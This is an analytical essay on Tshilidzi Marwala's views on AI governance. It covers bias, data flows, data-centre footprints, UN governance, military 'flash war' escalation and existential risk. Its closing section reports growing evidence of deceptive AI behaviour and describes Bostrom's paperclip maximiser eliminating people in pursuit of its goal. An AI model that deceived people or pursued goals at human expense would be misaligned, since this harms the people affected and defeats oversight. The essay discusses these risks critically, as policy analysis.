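A digital computer stores information in bits that are either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states, and this makes it much faster at certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, but not at computing in general. Both are tools, and a laboratory could use each for the work that suits it. The laboratory faces a trade-off only when it has goals, such as speed, cost and low energy use, and a limited budget. Treating a pair of tools like a pair of values makes the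 balancing problem look more uniform than it is.

### What there is to govern

In the same 2024 article, Marwala names data, algorithms, computing and applications as the four things to govern. Rules on data cover how organisations collect, store and analyse information and send it across borders. Rules on algorithms are meant to keep decisions accurate and free of discrimination. Computing includes data centres and the water they use. Applications are the ways people use AI, which affect jobs, among other things. The list is useful because a rule about one part can miss a problem in another. A company might collect its data lawfully and still use a model trained on it to make unfair decisions.

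By July 2026 Marwala was also describing law, governance and balance as three layers of one framework, in *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately*, for the United Nations University. Balance means admitting which goals conflict. Governance provides the institutions, data procedures and oversight to manage the conflict. Law defines rights and liability and makes the rest enforceable. For example, someone who wants to challenge an automated decision about welfare needs a legal right to do so, but that right is of little use if the engineers built a system that nobody can audit.

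He told a law conference the same month that "Law alone arrives too late", according to the University of Johannesburg's *Africa must shape its own AI future* (2026). That is true of lawsuits after an accident, but not of all law. A drug company needs approval before it can sell a medicine, and a legislature could require the same for some AI systems. Marwala also wants policymakers to settle the trade-offs before legislators draft a law. This is sensible drafting advice, but in a democracy people usually fight over such trade-offs in the legislature, and they may not settle them any earlier.

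### Accuracy and truth

One of Marwala's most frequent claims is that accuracy is not truth. He argued this at length in a July 2024 United Nations University article, *Never Assume That the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Information Equals the Truth*. Accuracy measures how well a model's outputs match some set of data, and the data may be a poor guide to what we want to know. Amazon's recruitment tool learned from past CVs, mostly from men, and marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The tool matched Amazon's hiring history, which did not show who could do the job.

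The warning is right, but Marwala's explanation of the problem is less convincing. He blames mean square error, a common training measure that averages the squared gaps between predictions and actual values. He argues that it suits continuous quantities such as temperature, but that truth is discrete, since he was either born in Duthuni or he wasn't. However, language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, using a measure designed for discrete choices. They make things up partly because likely text can be false. Marwala's example of a continuous value, a doctor who is right 81.3% of the time, is also calculated from diagnoses that are each right or wrong.

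In the same article, Marwala describes asking Google's chatbot Gemini about his grandmother, Tshianeo Marwala. Gemini instead described him, as a former head of the University of Johannesburg. He calls the answer accurate for him but not true of her, though it is simpler to call it inaccurate. Models have improved a great deal since then, and in Daily Maverick (2025) a generative AI practitioner complained that Marwala's concerns rest on "outdated assumptions". But better models do not remove the problem with Amazon's data. Despite his doubts, Marwala used Gemini to search for information for his 2024 book.

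In *The Algorithmic Problem in Artificial Intelligence Governance*, written for the United Nations University (2025), Marwala asks whether a system's 95% confidence in a diagnosis is enough to act on, and whether a 70% chance of reoffending should affect a sentence. The answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so 95% may be plenty for ordering another test but too little for surgery.

At the 2026 conference he questioned whether courts should rely on statistical systems where the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. This is a good objection to using a risk score as evidence of guilt, but a weaker one for bail and parole, where the court must forecast anyway and does not normally require that standard. The question in those cases is whether the system forecasts better and more fairly than the judge.

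### Companies, audits and lawmakers

Since 2022, MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group have asked a panel of experts to vote on statements about responsible AI, which here means companies' efforts to make their AI safe, fair and accountable. Marwala had 13 recorded votes as of February 2025.

| Year | Statement, shortened | Marwala's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible AI belongs on top management's agenda | Strongly agree |
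| 2022 | Companies should tie it to corporate social responsibility | Strongly agree |
| 2022 | It constrains AI-related innovation | Strongly disagree |
| 2022 | Mature programmes minimise AI failures | Agree |
| 2022 | Executives usually see it as a technology issue | Disagree |
| 2023 | Programmes deal effectively with risks from third-party tools | Disagree |
| 2023 | Most programmes are unprepared for generative AI | Agree |
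| 2023 | Companies should centralise its management | Neither |
| 2023 | Companies are investing enough in it | Disagree |
| 2024 | Organisations are expanding risk management enough | Disagree |
| 2024 | Organisations will be ready for the EU AI Act as it phases in | Disagree |
| 2024 | Companies should have to tell customers about their use of AI | Strongly agree |
| 2024 | International alignment on codes and standards is sufficient | Disagree |

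In 2025, the panel moved on to explainability and the accountability of general-purpose AI producers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025). In 2026, it turned to effects on the workforce, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact* (2026). Marwala has no recorded votes on these questions.

Marwala often agrees with the majority. Eighteen of 21 panellists wanted responsible AI on top management's agenda (Kiron, Renieris and Mills, 2022, *Why Top Management Should Focus on Responsible AI*). His comments are more distinctive, because he attributes four of his "disagree" votes to companies' pursuit of profit. He guessed, without giving a source, that about 20% of the companies aware of AI's risks were investing in responsible AI programmes.

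His view of innovation is less clear. In 2022 he strongly disagreed that responsible AI constrains innovation, saying that it addresses harmful innovation without hampering innovation as a whole. In 2023 he called for audits and minimum standards for AI tools, admitted they would slow development, and called this "a fair price to pay".

The two positions are compatible if innovation means useful results rather than speed. But audits delay useful tools as well as harmful ones, since nobody knows which is which until the audit is over. In the terms of Marwala's book, responsible practice requires no sacrifice only when a system is off the frontier, like C in the example, which the hospital can replace with something better on both counts. In his July 2026 article, Marwala lists the tension between innovation and caution among those that policymakers cannot avoid, and calls ignoring them a policy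 failure. By that standard, he should have agreed in 2022 that there was a constraint and argued that it was worth accepting.

Marwala has also become blunter about self-regulation. The abstract of *The Balancing Problem in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* presents self-regulation and government control as forces that must coexist. In the 2026 article he acknowledges that companies have technical knowledge and can respond quickly, but writes that self-regulation without democratic backing and enforceable accountability "simply reflects preferences". In *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, the philosopher Thomas Ferretti also gives government regulation priority, basing his case on a division of moral labour between governments and companies.

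The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* warns that policymakers rarely have the expertise AI requires, which can leave them dependent on the industry and under pressure to let it decide. Marwala's remedy is AI literacy for lawmakers. "You can't regulate what you don't fully understand", he told Geneva Solutions (2026) during the UN's July dialogue on AI governance. Taken literally, this would rule out regulating large neural networks, because even their developers do not fully understand them.

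Marwala takes a more reasonable position in a longer quotation in the United Nations University's *You Can't Regulate AI Without Fully Understanding It*. He says policymakers need not become engineers, but they should be able to ask the right questions, notice when a company's claims don't hold up, and write values such as fairness into enforceable law. He hopes an institute the university plans to open in Bologna will help. Literacy will not be enough if companies withhold the relevant facts, so independent testing and the disclosure rules he supports matter at least as much.

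### Energy, water and land

In the book's chapter on processors, Marwala compares the performance, cost, scalability, energy use and water use of CPUs and GPUs. CPUs have a few powerful cores suited to varied tasks, while GPUs have many simpler cores that work in parallel and suit neural networks. The better choice depends on the job. A GPU that draws four times as much power as a CPU but finishes in a tenth of the time uses 60% less energy. In his July 2026 article, he argues that regulators should treat such engineering decisions as policy because they cannot otherwise control AI's carbon footprint.

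Marwala had widened the argument in *The Algorithmic Thirst* (United Nations University, 2025). Data centres need electricity, and many power stations need water for cooling, so a drought can disrupt both. A change that saves energy could even backfire if making the new hardware takes more water. He recommends putting data centres near wind or solar power, which needs little water.

Marwala's more recent remarks draw on research from the university's Institute for Water, Environment and Health. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with five co-authors, estimates the carbon, water and land footprints of generating the electricity that data centres use.

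| Data centres worldwide | 2025 | 2030, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 448 TWh | 945 TWh |
| Carbon footprint | 189 million tonnes | 399 million tonnes |
| Water footprint | 4.5 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres |
| Land footprint | 6,900 km² | 14,500 km² |
| AI's share of electricity | about 20% | 40% |

The last row is needed to interpret the others. UNRIC's press release *UN Scientists* (2026) said that AI's water use would match the needs of 1.3 billion people by 2030, but that figure is for all data centres. At a 40% share, AI's water use would match the needs of about 520 million people. AI's electricity use would grow faster than the total for data centres, from about 90 to 378 TWh.

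The carbon projection may also be too high. It works out at about 0.42 kg per kilowatt-hour in both years, which implies that electricity will get no cleaner. Renewables now supply about 27% of data centres' electricity, and Fortune (2026) reports that they should meet half of the demand over the next five years.

The researchers found that reducing one of the three footprints (carbon, water and land) can increase the others. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint by 70% on average but multiplies the water footprint by more than 30 and the land footprint by 100. Measuring only carbon would miss these increases. Marwala likewise said in July 2026 that rules for AI infrastructure must account for energy, water and land, according to the United Nations University.

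UN Secretary-General António Guterres had taken up the report in June. He called on AI companies to disclose all three footprints and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030, according to the United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). Bioenergy counts as renewable, so a company could meet the energy target while using far more water and land. However, Guterres gave wind and solar as his examples of renewable energy, and the disclosures he asked for would reveal the extra water and land use.

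Global totals still do not show which places are affected. Data centres used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than all its urban households, and the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028. In Querétaro, Mexico, they draw on local water during long droughts. A payoff function that only added up litres would treat a litre used there the same as one used where rain is plentiful.

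## The Global South, the United Nations and the dangers of AI, 2020 to 2026

A model that is accurate overall can still do badly in Tshivenda, the language of the region where Marwala grew up. Since joining the United Nations University, he has often written about this kind of inequality and what the UN should do about it.

### Why models serve some people badly

Marwala's technical explanation, in *Not All Perfect (Yet)* (2025), is maximum likelihood estimation, a training method that looks for the weights under which the training data are most probable. For a language model, this means minimising a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each next piece of text. The total loss is an average over languages,

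L = s₁ℓ₁ + s₂ℓ₂ + …,

where s is a language's share of the training text and ℓ is the average loss on that language. If the model predicts all languages about equally well, one with 0.1% of the text accounts for about 0.1% of the loss. Halving the loss on that language would lower the total by 0.05%. If English makes up half the text, a 0.1% improvement in English would do the same. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to get the rare language right.

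Marwala again uses his grandmother, Tshianeo Marwala, as an example. ChatGPT told him that she was his wife, which he attributes to texts about public figures mentioning spouses more often than grandparents. That probably explains why the model guessed "wife", but it had to guess because its training data contained little or nothing about her. No training method can supply a missing fact. A better method could at most train the model to respond that it lacks the information.

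The same applies to languages. Developers can train a model on its rare-language texts more often, which raises s without abandoning maximum likelihood, but a model trained repeatedly on the same few texts starts to memorise them. Marwala suggests reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback, but a speaker of the language has to give or check that feedback. His other suggestions, more varied sources and cooperation with experts on neglected subjects, address the cause more directly.

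The shortage is large for African languages. *The African Languages Lab* (2025), a paper by a group that collects language data, reports a 20- to 70-fold gap in representation and describes a vicious circle in which little research leads to poor tools, which discourage further investment. Popular AI assistants typically give poor, inconsistent or wrong answers in isiNdebele and Sepedi, two of South Africa's official languages.

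### Avoidable and unavoidable bias

Algorithmic bias is systematic error in an AI system's outputs that disadvantages some groups. In *The dual faces of algorithmic bias*, Marwala (2024) divides it into two kinds. Avoidable bias comes from oversight or neglect, as when developers use unrepresentative data or build their own prejudices into the code. Unavoidable bias remains no matter how careful developers are, because some groups are small, definitions of fairness conflict and social norms change.

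He is right that definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose a medical test catches 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people, in two groups of 100. In the first group 50 people are sick, so the test flags 40 of them and 10 healthy people, and 80% of its alarms are correct. In the second group only 10 are sick, so the test flags 8 of them and 18 healthy people, and 31% of its alarms are correct. The test meets a standard of fairness that requires equal error rates but fails one that requires equally reliable alarms, and more data would not change that.

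Marwala's example of a small group is less convincing. The Ju/'Hoansi San of southern Africa number between 50,000 and 75,000, so there is little text in their language. He suggests transfer learning, in which a model first learns a related language with more data, and proposes isiXhosa. Both languages have clicks, which might help with speech recognition, but they belong to different language families, so isiXhosa's grammar and most of its vocabulary would help much less.

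Population also explains less than he implies. According to African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026), more than 12 million South Africans speak isiZulu and more than 70 million West Africans speak Hausa, yet both count as "low-resource" languages because so little text in them is online. With investment, the bias is avoidable for languages of that size. Marwala himself writes that representation depends on political and economic power, and he wants communities to take part in collecting the data. The African Languages Lab does this through a mobile platform where people translate between African languages without going through English.

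Classifying a bias as unavoidable can also excuse developers too easily. In *Will the Fourth Industrial Revolution deliver us unto the gods*, a column from November 2020, Marwala wrote that iris recognition works less well for Africans because the contrast between iris and pupil is lower. But this depends on the camera, because near-infrared light, which most commercial scanners use, brings out the texture of dark irises.

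### Synthetic data and deepfakes

*The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich, 2023) examines synthetic data as an option for the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific. Synthetic data are artificial records that developers generate to reproduce some statistical properties of measured data. They can fill gaps where measured data are missing, protect privacy and cost less than a survey.

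In the brief's invented example, a dataset has 20 men and 12 women, and the model is 97% accurate for men and 65% for women. Adding eight synthetic women raises the accuracy for women to 85%, a hoped-for improvement that nobody measured. A generator trained on only 12 women can vary and recombine their features, but it has no information about kinds of women who were not among the 12.

Marwala and his co-authors acknowledge this problem in the brief, warning that a narrow dataset produces narrow synthetic data. They also point out that text from language models is synthetic and is less accurate in Tshivenda than in English. Synthetic data therefore work worst where real data are scarcest, unless the generator draws on another source, such as a physical simulation or expert knowledge. Marwala and his co-authors recommend using such sources, labelling synthetic data, publishing measures of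 their quality and preferring real data where possible. CLEAR Global, which works on African speech recognition, has also explored using synthetic data to supplement data collected from people.

The same generators can make deepfakes. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces fake images or voices while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. In a 2020 column, Marwala welcomed the use of this technique to create artificial bodies for medical textbooks, but warned that forgers had already made fakes showing politicians in compromising situations. By October 2024 he was calling deepfakes a threat to global democracy, according to Mackay (2024) in *Addressing AI bias a moral imperative, says Prof Marwala*. Labelling helps only when producers are honest, because forgers will leave the label off.

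The column's optimism about elections has less support. Marwala attributed the record turnout in the 2020 US presidential election largely to technology in the voting process. He gave no evidence, and more than 40% of voters that year mailed in paper ballots.

### Data across borders

In *Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows*, Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich (2023) argue that AI needs varied data from around the world and that differing national rules make such data harder to share. Their ten proposals include common data protection standards, mutual recognition of national rules, strong encryption, and help for developing countries to build infrastructure. In a lecture the same month, reported by Tammik (2023) in *Insights from UNU Rector Tshilidzi Marwala on the governance of AI*, Marwala said that climate and sustainability data in particular must flow freely so that scientists can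 build better models.

One of the ten proposals is to "promote data localization", or keep data inside the country it comes from. This is odd, because the brief's introduction warns that localisation can harm markets and societies. The text under the proposal calls only for a balance between data flow and security, so the heading seems stronger than the authors intended.

Marwala returned to the question in *A Call to Action on AI and the Future of Economic Governance*, a United Nations University article from June 2025. He wrote that most of Africa's data travels to servers abroad, and called local data centres a matter of sovereignty. That is compatible with open data flows, since a country can build data centres without banning data transfers abroad. But free flow does not benefit everyone equally, because a company with large computing facilities can train a model on Kenyan data, while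 a Kenyan university with the same data may lack the computing power to do so.

In January 2024, *The world needs an International Decade for Data*, by Marwala and David Passarelli, proposed that the UN devote ten years to data. Passarelli directs the Centre for Policy Research at the United Nations University, which quotes their description of the present situation as an "unregulated wild West". A UN decade draws attention and can help coordinate programmes, but it creates no obligations.

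### What Marwala wants from the UN

Marwala argues that AI needs international rules because AI systems and their effects cross borders, so no country can govern them alone. In *Militarization of AI Has Severe Implications for Global Security and Warfare*, a July 2023 article republished by the United Nations University, he says the UN should help governments, companies and civil society agree on standards. He wants rules that adapt as the technology changes, and compares them to genetic algorithms, which improve solutions through repeated variation and selection.

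In 2024 he added that the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights should shape these rules. He presented the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had adopted that September, as a guide. He also admitted that "we talk more than we do", referring to organisations like his own.

Marwala wants governments to invest in digital infrastructure and use mechanism design to reward responsible innovation. In Times Higher Education's *Ensure universities not 'cast aside' in AI development, v-c urges* (2025), he said universities should work more closely with companies because they no longer have enough computing capacity to keep up alone. He also said that the United States and China account for over 80% of all investment in AI, and called for "some form of rebalancing". Closer ties may give universities more computing power but make them somewhat less independent, which matters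 if governments want them to test the companies' claims.

None of these proposals includes a new AI agency. The UN's own advisory body raised the possibility of one in *Governing AI for Humanity*, alongside a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a global fund. Chesterman and Hall (2026), who were both involved in that body's work, now argue for an agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. It would maintain shared evidence, support common safety tests and incident reporting, and help governments build expertise, but it would not license every model. The National Taxpayers Union's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* objects that AI raises problems too varied for a single agency. That is a good argument against one regulator for medicine, weapons and copyright, but a weaker one against the limited agency Chesterman and Hall describe.

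Marwala's formal role in the UN's work on AI is as a member of the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Before the meeting, Marwala interviewed its co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, for the United Nations University's *The Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. During the meeting, he argued in the press for AI literacy among lawmakers.

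### Rules without computers

The Dialogue lets every country take part but cannot compel a state or a company to do anything. Marwala's answer is national law, which he describes as the layer that makes the rest enforceable. This works for a company's conduct inside a country that has good laws and competent regulators, but it does not let Malawi inspect a model in California before its release.

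The leading AI powers also have little reason to accept limits from everyone else. Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) reports Tammsaar as saying that frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose models, are basically concentrated in the United States and China. That July, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum on advanced AI in an article that, as Chesterman and Hall noted, did not mention the UN. Marwala wants the balance of power to change but does not explain what would make the two countries agree to it.

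Chesterman and Hall would start without them, with a coalition of willing states. Their list of likely members includes Britain, Germany, India and the Gulf states, but no African country. The coalition could move faster than the UN, but it would lack the universal membership that they see as the UN's main advantage.

A third objection is that rules matter less than who owns the infrastructure. The South African Institute of International Affairs argues in *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026) that the owners set the terms. The United States and China host roughly 86% of the world's data centre capacity and Africa about 1%. India requires companies to store some data locally but still depends on American platforms to process it.

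The local data centres Marwala calls for are only a partial answer. SAIIA points out that a data centre in Africa may still run on American chips, and that it needs electricity. Kenya suspended a billion-dollar project in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity. SAIIA recommends that countries pool their computing power, support small open-source models and negotiate together for better access.

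Power can come from access to customers as well as from ownership. The European Union owns far less computing capacity than the United States, but its data protection law binds American companies because they want European customers. African countries have less purchasing power, so they would probably have to bargain as a group to have a similar effect. They also need officials who can do the work. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after at least six of its 67 academic references turned out to be fabricated, which lends some support to Marwala's view on literacy.

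Secretary-General Guterres went further than Marwala on 23 November 2026, when he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Independent oversight would address the enforcement problem better than another set of principles. But the overseers would need access to the companies' models, and only a few governments can force companies to grant it.

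### Military AI

In a 2023 article, Marwala singles out weapons as an area that needs global regulation. He lists the dangers, including escalation, an arms race and hijacking by enemies, and asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon harms someone by mistake. He does not explain how escalation would happen.

*The Politics of Speed*, an article Marwala wrote for the United Nations University (April 2026), describes how AI predictions could lead to what he calls a "flash war". One country's AI estimates a 70% chance that an adversary will attack, and its forces take up a defensive position. The adversary's AI classifies this as preparation for an attack and responds, which seems to confirm the first prediction. Each side reacts to what it expects the other to do, and the exchange may move too fast for diplomats to intervene.

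Suppose each side answers any increase in the other's readiness with one k times as large. If k is 0.5, a false alarm of size 1 leads to responses of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total, including the alarm, levels off at 2. If k is 1.2, each response is 20% larger than the last, and the tenth is about six times as large as the original alarm. Speed does not affect whether the responses keep growing, but it determines whether ten rounds take ten weeks or a second, and so whether anybody has time to stop them.

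Marwala proposes three controls:

- Limits on how quickly a model can update itself without human oversight.
- Auditable records in systems built into weapons and sensors.
- A "human buffer" in important decisions, with people either "in the loop" or "on the loop".

The records would help investigators after a disaster but would not prevent it. The human buffer is the most useful of the three, because a commander can decline to respond as well as delay a response. The buffer can be a person in the loop, who has to approve an action before it happens, or a person on the loop, who only watches and can step in. The second is no use if the exchange is over in milliseconds. Marwala also writes that AI embedded in a missile is nearly impossible to govern after launch. That suggests deciding beforehand which weapons to allow, but he doesn't propose a ban.

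His own early research strengthens the warning. When his neural networks predicted conflict, they were right only about one time in 25, so a military that reacted automatically to similar predictions would mostly be reacting to false alarms.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. In 2023 Guterres urged states to conclude binding rules by 2026. Neither of Marwala's articles discusses these talks, although his controls would need an agreement of this kind. Without one, a country that slows down its own systems while its rival does not may feel it has only made itself easier to attack.

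### Existential risk

In his November 2020 column, Marwala considered whether machines might conspire to eliminate humanity. He called the threat real but minimal, partly because each machine could do only a narrow range of tasks. AlphaGo, which had beaten a human champion at the board game Go, could not drive or make coffee, and the chess computer Deep Blue could not console a bereaved person. His other reason was that machines would need consciousness to intend harm, and whether they could have it was an open question.

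The first reason no longer holds. By late 2026 a single model can write software, prove new theorems and talk to someone about grief. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told Kawamori that AI is approaching or surpassing human abilities in many domains. He added that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI is growing, and that there is no scientific guarantee that more capable systems won't cause catastrophic harm.

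The second reason was weak from the start, because a system can do harm by pursuing a goal without being conscious. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to keep a company from running out of paperclips eliminates anyone in its way. The objection in Bizcommunity is that this is a narrow view of superintelligence, which should involve superior understanding. But a machine could fully understand that people don't want to die and still have no goal that gives this any weight.

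Marwala's own examples illustrate this. AlphaGo pursued victory at Go and chose moves that surprised experts, and no one had to assume it was conscious. His method for turning wars into peace produced a solution that involved moving two capital cities apart, because nothing in the calculation ruled it out. Such a search is harmless when its results stay on paper, but it could be dangerous in a system that can act on them.

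*The Politics of Speed* ends by warning of humanity's "potential destruction", though none of the machines it describes is conscious or wants a war. Marwala does not mention that this contradicts his earlier condition. Rennie Naidoo, a professor of information systems, makes the general point in Wits University's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* (2026) that AI can cause major harm without ambitions of its own. Naidoo thinks giving an unreliable system access and authority without sufficient oversight is enough.

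Marwala has written little about frontier AI as a danger in itself. *AI and emerging technologies are powerful tools*, a 2021 column he wrote with a Johannesburg colleague, Ndzendze, is about the decline of democracy and the risk of authoritarianism. The publications listed in the United Nations University's *Tshilidzi Marwala* cover subjects such as work, data, bias and computer chips, and none of the titles refers to superintelligence or loss of control.

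His closest later statement is in the June 2025 article on economic governance, where he quotes the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho. Carvalho warns against fixating on the technical problem of controlling AI and says the pressing problem is "humans versus humans in the wake of AI". Marwala agrees and concludes that the true challenge is to prevent inequality and instability and to share the benefits fairly.

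This is a reasonable priority for someone concerned with poor countries, but only if the control problem is solved or remote, and Marwala does not argue that it is either. The two problems are also connected, because companies and states that compete for power have less time to check whether their systems are safe, and an AI system that its developers cannot control would endanger countries that had no say in building it.
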